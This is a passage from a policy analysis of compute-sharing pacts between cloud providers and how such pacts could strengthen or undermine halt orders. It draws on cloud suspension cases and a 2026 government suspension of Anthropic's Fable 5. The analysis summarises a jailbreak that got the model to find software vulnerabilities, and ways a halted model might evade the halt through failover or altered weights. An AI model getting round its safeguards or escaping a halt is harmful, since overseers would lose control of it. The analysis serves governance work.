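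Backups in the same region did not help either. At the end of April, AWS told customers to move whatever they could still reach and to restore the rest from remote backups, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. Customers without remote backups could not restore what they could not reach. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page from the database company, warned that its customers' workloads in Bahrain could not move to other regions and that backup and restore did not work there. A pact would not have helped these customers, because a rival that lent them chips still could not supply data that existed only on machines nobody could reach.

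Banks also faced a legal obstacle. Gulf countries usually require them to keep customer data inside the country, so moving to a cloud region abroad could break the rules. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the choice between going without a foreign backup and risking severe fines. By 10 March, the UAE's central bank had issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026).

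Here the regulator relaxed its own rule for a limited time, and the cloud companies did not decide that the emergency had suspended the law. A pact could treat halt orders the same way. An outage would never cancel an order, and only the issuing body or a court above it could make an exception.

A pact with a rival in the same country would in principle have solved the residency problem by keeping the data onshore, but the rival's data centres would have been exposed to the same attacks. CIO Insider's *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* (2026) reports that Microsoft, too, might move work out of the Gulf, and that large cloud companies were urgently seeking capacity in Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad and Kochi, particularly for banks. A customer that wanted both a different provider and a safer location would have needed something like the arrangement TeleGeography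 suggests, with main systems on AWS in the Gulf and emergency recovery on Microsoft's or Google's cloud in Europe. The private link between AWS and Google makes it easier to keep recovery copies on Google's cloud up to date.

### How much a pact can promise when chips are scarce

Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that a provider's other data centres in a zone can normally take over from one that fails, but may not have enough capacity for all the work if several fail. The customers in these accounts were mostly banks and software companies, which probably relied mainly on ordinary processors, and AI chips are harder to find. Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce capacity for AI inference is.

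Suppose provider A loses a site with 100,000 AI chips. Provider B has 400,000 similar chips, but its own customers are using 95 percent of them. The 20,000 idle chips can handle a fifth of the displaced work. To take the rest, B would have to free another 80,000 chips, which is 21 percent of the chips its customers are using. Those customers have done nothing wrong, and their contracts may forbid B from taking the chips away. If the pact says only that B will help "where capacity allows", B can meet its obligation by taking a fifth of the work, or less if its customers are using more chips than usual.

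A firm promise of backup capacity requires a reserve, and a pact could save money by letting providers share one. Suppose five providers each want to be able to survive the loss of one 100,000-chip site. Acting alone, each would need 100,000 spare chips, or 500,000 in total. With a pact, the four unaffected providers would share the load, so each provider would need only 25,000 spare chips, or 125,000 in total.

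This would still be expensive. SpaceX's lease to Google works out at about $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, 25,000 idle chips would cost each provider about $210 million a month. The saving also depends on disasters happening one at a time. If two members each lost a site in the same week, the other three would have 75,000 reserved chips for work that needs 200,000. The commercial standby centres of the 1980s faced the same problem. Isaac notes that some limited the number of subscribers in areas prone to floods or earthquakes. If two clients had a disaster at once, some centres served whoever had called first, and others let the clients decide between themselves.

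B could rent out its reserve until it was needed. Some hardware vendors in the 1980s let customers use a standby centre for overflow work, provided they left immediately if another customer had a disaster. Cloud companies now sell discounted "spot" capacity on similar terms and can take it back at short notice. If B filled its reserve with such jobs, it would lose only part of the normal rent, and the customers it displaced would have agreed to this in advance. Training runs that save frequent checkpoints would suit this arrangement. B would need a fast and reliable way to stop its customers' jobs, which it could also use to carry out halt orders.

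A shortage of capacity at centre B won't keep a halted model out, because running a finished model takes so few chips, but it does make checking each workload easier to justify. If B can take only a fifth of centre A's displaced work, it has to choose which workloads to accept anyway, and asking A whether anyone had halted them would add little delay as long as A could answer.

### Pools of smaller European providers

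Smaller providers have more reason to share, because few have distant regions of their own. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, backs Fulcrum, a project that develops open-source software for pooling members' infrastructure so they can compete with the large American providers. Such pooling would make it normal for one company's customers to run workloads on another company's machines, even outside emergencies.

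Scheduling software can find a free machine in the pool, but members would need contracts to guarantee each other capacity for overflow and to require each other to refuse a customer that one of them has suspended. Without that duty to refuse, a suspension could easily fail. Suppose a customer buys service from one member and its job runs on a second member's machines. The second member discovers that the job is harmful and stops it. If the scheduling software registers only that a machine has become unavailable, it may send the job to a third member, which has no reason to turn it away.

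## Customers cut off by one cloud provider: Parler, Unit 8200 and Railway

Even without a pool or pact, a suspended customer can start again with any other provider willing to sign a contract. Three public cases give an idea of how easy that is: the social network Parler, the Israeli military's Unit 8200, and Railway, a company that hosts other people's software.

| | Parler, 2021 | Unit 8200, 2025 | Railway, 2026 |
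|---|---|---|---|
| Who suspended it | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud, by an automated action |
| Ground | Posts encouraging violence | Mass surveillance of civilians | A mistake, according to Railway |
| Notice | About a day | No set period, but seven weeks of publicity | None, according to Railway |
| What it lost | All its hosting | Some storage and AI services | Everything it ran on Google |
| Where it went | SkySilk, a small host | Reportedly AWS, unconfirmed | Back to Google, with plans to rely on it less |
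| Time to recover | Five weeks | Data reportedly moved before the cut-off | About eight hours |
| Did the next provider know? | Yes | The allegations were public, but Amazon did not comment | AWS already served Railway |

### Parler's five weeks offline

Parler was popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account just before midnight Pacific time the next day. Over the preceding weeks AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and had concluded that Parler could not keep such posts off its site. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it.

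Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal court in Seattle for an emergency order making AWS restore the service. It argued that AWS owed it 30 days' notice and had conspired with Parler's competitor Twitter. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. She found that the contract allowed AWS to suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. She saw very little evidence of a conspiracy, and she did not think the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content. Her ruling covered only the emergency request. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court instead.

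By then Parler had been back online since 15 February, hosted by SkySilk, a small California company that knew who its new customer was. SkySilk's chief executive said the company did not condone hate but did not want to judge what people posted.

Technical work probably accounts for only part of the five weeks Parler was offline. Parler told the court that several large hosts had turned it down. AWS could not make them refuse, so each decided for itself, in a month when hosting Parler would have brought a lot of bad publicity. Their refusals kept Parler offline for longer than AWS could have alone, until one company agreed to host it.

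### Unit 8200 and the data that may have left early

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* relays an allegation by three sources inside the unit that the recordings helped officers prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

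Microsoft has confirmed much less than was reported. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the company had found evidence for "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, confirm the airstrike allegation or discuss where any data had gone.

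According to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, the archive held as much as 8,000 TB in a Dutch data centre. Unnamed sources said that Unit 8200 moved it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to AWS. Amazon and the Israeli military did not reply to questions from the Guardian or, later, from CBS News.

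The Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleges in a complaint that the recordings went instead from European servers to Israel, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. Both claims could be true, since AWS has data centres in Israel, but nobody involved has publicly confirmed that AWS received the archive.

The reported timing is at least plausible. An archive of 8,000 TB is 4,000 times the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, but a connection running at a full 100 gigabits per second could transfer it in a little over seven days. Microsoft cut off the services seven weeks after the article appeared. If the sources are right, the customer had already moved its data by then and lost only the use of Microsoft's machines and software.

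Microsoft could have prevented this by freezing the storage on the day of the article, but at that point it had only a newspaper's allegations, and an earlier review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The new review was also slow to produce reliable findings because Microsoft does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. It relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

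A receiving provider would face the same difficulty, and would often have to decide on evidence that the original provider itself finds incomplete. If AWS had asked Microsoft what was in the archive, Microsoft could have described the customer's storage use and the services it had bought, but could not have confirmed the contents.

### Railway's nine-minute suspension

Railway runs software for about 3 million users, who supply only the code. After repeated trouble with Google Cloud, it had moved its hosting onto its own hardware by March 2025, but it kept its main database and its API (the interface through which other programs send it requests) on Google. The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning* (2026) reports that Railway considered this "well within our risk model". In early 2026 it rented extra machines from both AWS and Google to meet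 growing demand.

On 19 May an automated action by Google Cloud suspended many accounts, including Railway's production account. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) call the suspension incorrect and put it at 22:20 UTC, although their timeline shows health checks failing from 22:10. Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

Railway says it had no warning, despite paying Google about $2 million a month. Google gave no public explanation, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). The closest account of Google's side is an unattributed passage in TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026), which says that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Sharwood's *Google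 Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (2026) reports that one of Railway's engineers suggested the company had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. Perhaps one of Railway's users was mining cryptocurrency and Google's system flagged the whole account, but nobody has confirmed this.

Railway's machines at AWS and in its own data centres kept running throughout. A user's request to a program on Railway first goes to an edge proxy, which forwards it to whichever machine is running the program. The proxy finds that machine in a routing table that it gets from Railway's control plane, which ran on Google Cloud.

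The proxies held temporary copies of the table, so traffic to the other sites continued at first. At 22:35 the copies began to expire. The proxies could not fetch new ones and returned "not found" errors, although the programs were still running. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program on Railway in any region.

Failover software monitoring these programs from outside would have classified them as dead. If it had started replacements at another provider, two copies of each would have been running. This would be harmless for a web page, but duplicate AI agents could place the same order twice or undo each other's work. B would therefore need to check both whether the original is still running and whether somebody has halted it.

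After regaining the account, Railway still had to recover its disks, network and machines separately. The disks were ready by 23:54, but the network did not return until about 01:30. Railway then held back its users' queued software updates so that they would not all run at once. The code-hosting site GitHub began to limit Railway's requests because so many were being retried, which blocked some logins and builds. Khanduri and De Arkland date the end of the outage to 06:14, so Railway needed almost eight hours to recover from a suspension that Google had lifted after nine minutes.

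Meanwhile, users could not fetch their own database backups because they needed Railway's dashboard or API. According to InfoQ, one customer wrote that it had made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure. It presumably had a copy of its software outside Railway.

Railway accepted responsibility for a design that let one supplier take down everything. It said it would change the design so that its proxies could get their routes as long as any path between its clouds survived. It also planned to spread its database across AWS and its own hardware, so that the remaining copies could keep working if one cloud disappeared, and to keep Google only as a backup. A compute-sharing pact should likewise run its halt register on more than one provider's cloud. If the register ran only on A's cloud, an outage at A would stop the other providers from checking who had been halted just as A's customers arrived.

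### What a pact would add for a suspended customer

Customers can already get around a suspension, although three cases are weak evidence of how often they succeed. Well-known customers attract attention when they return, whereas a small company that never finds another host may close unnoticed. None of the three was trying to restart a frontier AI model like the one that the Fable 5 order stopped in June 2026. A pact could make such a restart easier by speeding it up, reserving capacity for it, and obliging another provider to accept it.

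How much time a pact would save depends on the customer. Parler might have been back online within hours instead of five weeks if it had kept an account and a recent copy of its site ready at a second provider. A pact would have saved Unit 8200 little or no time if the unit did move its data in early August.

Reserved capacity would matter more to an AI developer than it would have to Parler, which ran on ordinary servers that many companies rent out. The current chip shortage makes it hard to restart a halted training run. In the earlier example, five providers each kept 25,000 chips in reserve, so if one halted a run that needed 20,000, any of the other four could take it on. If the suspended developer had a claim on those chips, the pact would remove what may be the biggest obstacle to restarting.

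An obligation to accept displaced customers would change the position of a customer like Parler most. The hosts that rejected Parler were free to do so, and Judge Rothstein declined to make AWS take it back. If a pact had required its members to take any displaced customer, a member that refused Parler would have broken its contract, and Parler would have had a right to service from AWS's rivals in the pact.

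Some customers may already have similar protection. Israel's government has a $1.2 billion cloud contract, Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. *Secret details of Israel's mammoth deal with Google and Amazon revealed*, Global Village Space's summary of an investigation by the Guardian and its Israeli partners, reports that the contract bars both companies from restricting the government's access even if it breaks their terms of use. If the clause exists and covers Unit 8200's work, Amazon would have had little freedom to refuse the archive on the same grounds as Microsoft. A careless pact could give every customer of every member the protection that a large government negotiated for itself.

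The simplest remedy is to limit the duty to outages. B would have to take customers whose machines had failed, but could decide whether to accept those that A had suspended. Suspended customers could still look for a willing host, as Parler did, but the pact would not help them.

### Why members should not copy every suspension

A stricter pact might require every member to refuse a customer that any one of them had suspended. This would have kept Parler off the other members' clouds, but not off SkySilk's unless SkySilk had joined. It would also have forced every other member to refuse Railway when Google suspended it by mistake. AWS would have had to stop the Railway machines still running there, and when Google reversed its decision nine minutes later, Railway would have had to recover on two clouds instead of one.

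If a company has accounts at two providers, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly suspending it in any year, the chance that both do so in the same year is one in a million, assuming the mistakes are independent. If each provider copies the other's suspensions, a mistake by either one cuts the company off from both, and the chance rises to about one in 500. The real difference would be smaller, because both providers could be misled by the same evidence, such as spam sent from a hacked account. But companies pay for a second provider largely to avoid depending on the first one's judgement, and automatic copying would remove most of that benefit.

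SSLMate, another Google Cloud customer, reports similar mistakes. In *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again*, on agwa.name, it describes three suspensions without notification in 2024 and 2025. During one of them, it says, Google asked for SSLMate's project identification numbers, which the company could not look up because it was locked out.

In 2024 Google also deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in both of the regions that hosted it. The Stack quotes Google's explanation that its staff had left a setting blank, which gave the service a fixed term with automatic deletion at the end. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without the backup it kept with another company. If a rule had required that company to copy Google's action, UniSuper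 could have lost the backup too.

A may correctly suspend a customer for reasons that don't concern B. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* allow the company to cut off customers for missed payments and suspected fraud as well as for breaking its terms of service. If a hospital is in a dispute with A over an invoice, B has no safety reason to refuse the hospital. Delay can also harm the customer, because Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months. The guidelines let the customer appeal but do not mention telling other providers.

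Copying suspensions would be especially harsh on customers that serve others. A register entry naming Railway would have shut out about 3 million users, most of whom had presumably done nothing to prompt Google's suspension. If Google was targeting one user's mining program, the entry should have named that program. But Google may not have been able to identify it, because a provider that rents machines to a hosting company often can't see what each of that company's users is doing.

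B would also be wrong to ignore suspensions altogether. Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 after a review of several weeks, and AWS had complained to Parler repeatedly before cutting it off. B should give decisions like these more weight than an automated sweep across many accounts. A register could record who made each decision, on what ground, and whether a person had reviewed it. B could then ask A about an unreviewed suspension, and refuse the customer automatically only when a court order also bound B or A had documented a serious danger.

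If A suspends a customer without review, the pact could give A an hour to confirm or withdraw the suspension before B decides whether to help. Google would have withdrawn Railway's suspension well within that hour. From 22:29 onwards, nobody wanted Railway's services stopped, so the rest was an ordinary outage, and B could have spent the next seven and a half hours helping.

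## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours their developer, Anthropic, had withdrawn them from its own service and begun withdrawing them from rival clouds. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. Parler, Unit 8200 and Railway, by contrast, each lost one provider while others remained free to serve them.

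### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

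Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

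The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

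On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own service on 1 July. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days before the suspension, which kept it offline for more than 18 days.

Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the people the order covered. A receiving provider that waived its know-your-customer check in an emergency would have the same problem, and could apply a similar order only to everyone or to no one. Even a careful check might not be enough, because many people use Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic's customer is then that company rather than the user.

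### How long the cut-off took

Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 pm Eastern time, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), but some users still had access. One of them, the software developer Simon Willison, ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. His blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the last successful reply came at 9:57:59 pm and the next attempt failed at 9:59:00.

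This user therefore lost access about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order and 69 minutes after the status notice. Others may have lost access earlier or later.

This is more than 470 times the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for stopping a research job. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic presumably first had to read a legal letter and work out how to comply.

Fable 5's customers had no weights to copy, because they only sent prompts and received answers. If they had held the weights, 4 hours and 38 minutes would have been ample time to move them. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry about 208 TB in that time, or roughly a hundred copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

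### What happened on the other clouds

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered Fable 5. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's notice about Bedrock, its service for using AI models. AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". It gave the government's directive as Anthropic's reason and did not mention a separate order to AWS.

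There is less detail about Google and Microsoft. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its removal. But when the newer Claude Sonnet 5 came out at the end of June, Google Cloud told developers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon", so it must have been unavailable. Anthropic also promised on 30 June to re-enable access on all three clouds.

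Microsoft-owned GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all its Copilot coding products after Anthropic's announcement (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft kept selling other Claude models. It made Claude generally available in Foundry on 29 June, a day before the controls ended (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026).

Some developers reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to many AI companies. Two gateway operators, Vercel and Netlify, also posted notices. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said Vercel did not know whether the model would ever return. Netlify reported failing requests the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

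| Route | Cut-off or first notice (Eastern time) | Who acted | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Notice at 8:50 pm on 12 June; Willison's access ended by 9:59 pm | Anthropic | 1 July |
| AWS | Notice at 9:26 pm on 12 June | AWS, at Anthropic's request | Soon after 1 July |
| Google Cloud | Exact time unclear | Unclear | Soon after 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | Exact time unclear | Unclear | Soon after 1 July |
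| GitHub Copilot | Notice on 12 June | GitHub, following Anthropic | 1 July |
| Vercel | Exact time unclear | Vercel | 1 July |
| Netlify | Notice at 4:25 am on 13 June | Anthropic, whose suspension made requests fail | Unclear |

No route appears to have stayed open to the public for long, although some Google or Foundry customers may have kept access later into the night. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a monitor that tested Anthropic's service and the reseller OpenRouter every five minutes, continued to list the model as suspended. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any supplier was still sending their requests to the two models.

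In services that offered Fable 5 to their own users, the halt looked like a fault. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, opened an incident because users who selected Fable 5 got errors. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) describes high error rates that fell only after staff removed the model from the product. Netlify marked its own incident as resolved on 15 June, 16 days before Fable 5 came back. Its staff probably meant that they had nothing more to do, but failover software reading the incident page could have treated the model as available again.

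Anthropic's error message was ambiguous for software too. It used the code 404 (not found) rather than 451 (withheld for legal reasons). The accompanying text linked to Anthropic's statement, but a program that checked only the code could not tell a halted model from a misspelled model name. A 404 was still better than a 503 (temporary fault), which could have led programs to keep trying.

### Why the halt held across rival clouds

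The halt was effective because every cloud provider got the model from the same developer, and that developer complied. AWS presumably had the technical means to keep Fable 5 running on Bedrock, but it had little reason to. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and AWS would have had to defy its supplier and risk breaking export-control law.

A compute-sharing pact would have made almost no difference to the suspension. Google could not have served Fable 5 to AWS's users, because Anthropic was withdrawing the model from Google as well. A pact is therefore unlikely to undermine a halt when the model is closed and its developer cooperates.

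### If the order had gone to someone else, or the weights had been public

If the Commerce Department had sent its order only to AWS, and Anthropic had kept offering Fable 5 on other clouds, customers whose gateway could reach the model through several clouds would barely have noticed. Others could have opened an account with Google or Microsoft. The main limit would have been chips, since Google might not have had enough idle machines for AWS's users. A compute-sharing pact's reserve would have supplied the missing chips, so the halt would only have moved the traffic from one cloud to another.

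A developer might also refuse. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to White House AI adviser David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details. Either way, Fable 5 stayed up for almost nine hours after the 1 pm call and came down only after a binding order.

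If Anthropic had defied the order, the government would have had to turn to Anthropic's compute providers. It might have needed a separate order for each one, and a provider that froze Anthropic's whole account would also have stopped its other models. Meanwhile, Anthropic could have moved the weights to a provider not under an order, perhaps abroad. A compute-sharing pact that required providers to accept any displaced customer would do the most harm in this situation, because it could oblige the new provider to run the suspended models.

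If the weights had been public, no one could have withdrawn the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain an open-weight model once it is published. Cloud providers could still refuse to host the model, but they would first have to recognise it among their customers' private files. Comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list of banned models would catch only careless users, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

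### Sending users to Opus 4.8

Willison received an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic did not reroute these requests itself. GitLab's users also had to choose another model by hand.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and automatically sends the request to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) shows Vercel's customers how to set up similar rerouting by listing substitute models, which the gateway tries in order if Fable 5 refuses.

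This kind of failover keeps the service working without undoing the halt, but that depends on which models and clouds are on the list. If a list had included Fable 5 at a second cloud, failover would have undone a halt that applied only to the first. Greenberg Traurig told companies to look for old model names and fallback settings that still pointed to either suspended model.

A substitute model also does the job less well and needs its own machines. In GitHub's tests, Fable 5 had completed equivalent coding tasks with fewer steps and less text than earlier Opus models. On the night of the suspension, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm Eastern time, according to the status tracker IsDown (2026). This was four minutes after Willison's script failed. Displaced Fable 5 users may have overloaded the older model, but it had errors earlier that week too, so the timing could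 be a coincidence. If a halt did overload a substitute, a pact could help by lending chips to run it.

The substitute must also lack whatever made the first model dangerous. Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. If the ability to find them was the danger, moving users to Opus 4.8 did not reduce it.

### The dispute over the order

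The government seems to have worried about more than those findings. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that the government needed time to harden its own systems before anything that powerful came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further concern that a Chinese organisation might have gained access to Mythos.

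Officials also say they tried persuasion first. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

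Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later gave that task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. The company argued that recalling models on such grounds across the industry would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate to it.

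This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak did little harm. It is weaker evidence against the risk that another jailbreak might release abilities that only Mythos has, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Still, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic's new classifier had blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and the company had promised closer cooperation, including early access to future models. The classifier could not have removed the broader risk, so either officials came to think that risk was smaller than they had feared, or the cooperation mattered to them as much as the classifier.

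Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler said such letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications get.

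Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, while the order covered all foreign nationals. It also questions whether answering a prompt counts as exporting the model, since the user never sees the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

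Outsiders had trouble finding out what would end the suspension. On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter that lifted the controls reserves the right to reimpose them, sets no criteria for doing so, and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

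### The risk of giving a halt too much reach

A compute-sharing pact could make an order like this more powerful. In June, the worldwide halt depended on Anthropic's decision to comply. If every member of a pact had to refuse any model in a shared halt register, a single entry could remove a model from all of them, even while its developer was contesting the order in court. That would be very useful against a dangerous model, but just as useful to an official who wanted to punish a company, or to a competitor that could persuade the official to act.

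Amazon is a poor example of such a competitor, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. But only about a day passed between its call and the worldwide withdrawal, and the companies that depended on Fable 5 had no say in the decision. A mistaken order would have taken effect as quickly as a justified one, as Google's mistaken suspension of Railway did, and would have affected far more people.

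The American order also cut off users in allied countries. If a register covered several countries, a European member's contract might require it to enforce such an order against European customers, which the agreement between Delos and Microsoft aims to prevent. If members instead weighed a foreign order as they would another provider's suspension, orders would be harder to misuse, but a halt would be slower when the danger was real.

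Each entry in the register would have to state which users it covered and which conditions would end it, as well as whether the model was allowed. The letter of 26 June, for example, permitted Mythos 5 only for named organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained off for everyone. Entries could expire unless the issuer renewed them, so that a private letter could not keep a model off indefinitely without fresh justification. The register's operator would then need to warn the issuer well before the deadline, so that a dangerous model did not return because somebody forgot to renew its entry.

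## What laws and compute-governance proposals ask of providers

Some laws let a government order an AI model off the market, and researchers have proposed many ways for compute providers to enforce such orders. However, none of the laws discussed below requires a provider to check, before starting a workload, whether another provider has halted it. Members of a compute-sharing pact would have to take on that duty by contract.

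### California's vetoed shutdown clause

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Section 22604 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any machines a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

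The duty would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", broadly one that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and over $100 million to train. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example could run on two eight-chip servers, far below that level. Operators would probably use the same controls to stop small and large customers, but the clause did not require this.

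The clause also left open who could order a shutdown and on what grounds. An operator that stopped a customer would have had no duty to tell other operators. The fines were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. Under the lease described earlier, Google pays SpaceX $50,000 in rent about every two and a half minutes. The state's Attorney General could also have asked a court to order compliance, which would probably have mattered more than the fines.

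The same section would have made operators identify these large customers, record how they paid and why they wanted the machines, and assess whether they planned to train a covered model. If a customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator would have had to redo the checks before each use. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the shutdown ability among these know-your-customer requirements. This grouping makes sense because an operator can't stop everything a customer is running until it knows which accounts belong to that customer. The section had no exception for emergencies, so B could not have waived the checks for a large customer displaced from A. Pact members would have needed to do the checks in advance.

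SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept none of this. The law (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It also revives SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster. It does not require a company that only rents out machines to identify its customers or be able to stop their workloads.

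### Who can order a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model has raised serious concern about a systemic risk across the EU. "Provider" here means the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, not the one that rents out the machines.

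Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. This process is closer to the one Anthropic asked for after the Fable 5 directive, but it would probably take much longer than the few hours in which the Commerce Department acted.

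Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft only for their own general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use it to order AWS to stop running another company's model. If a developer refused to withdraw its model, the Commission could fine the developer, but it would need another legal basis to make the cloud provider shut the model down.

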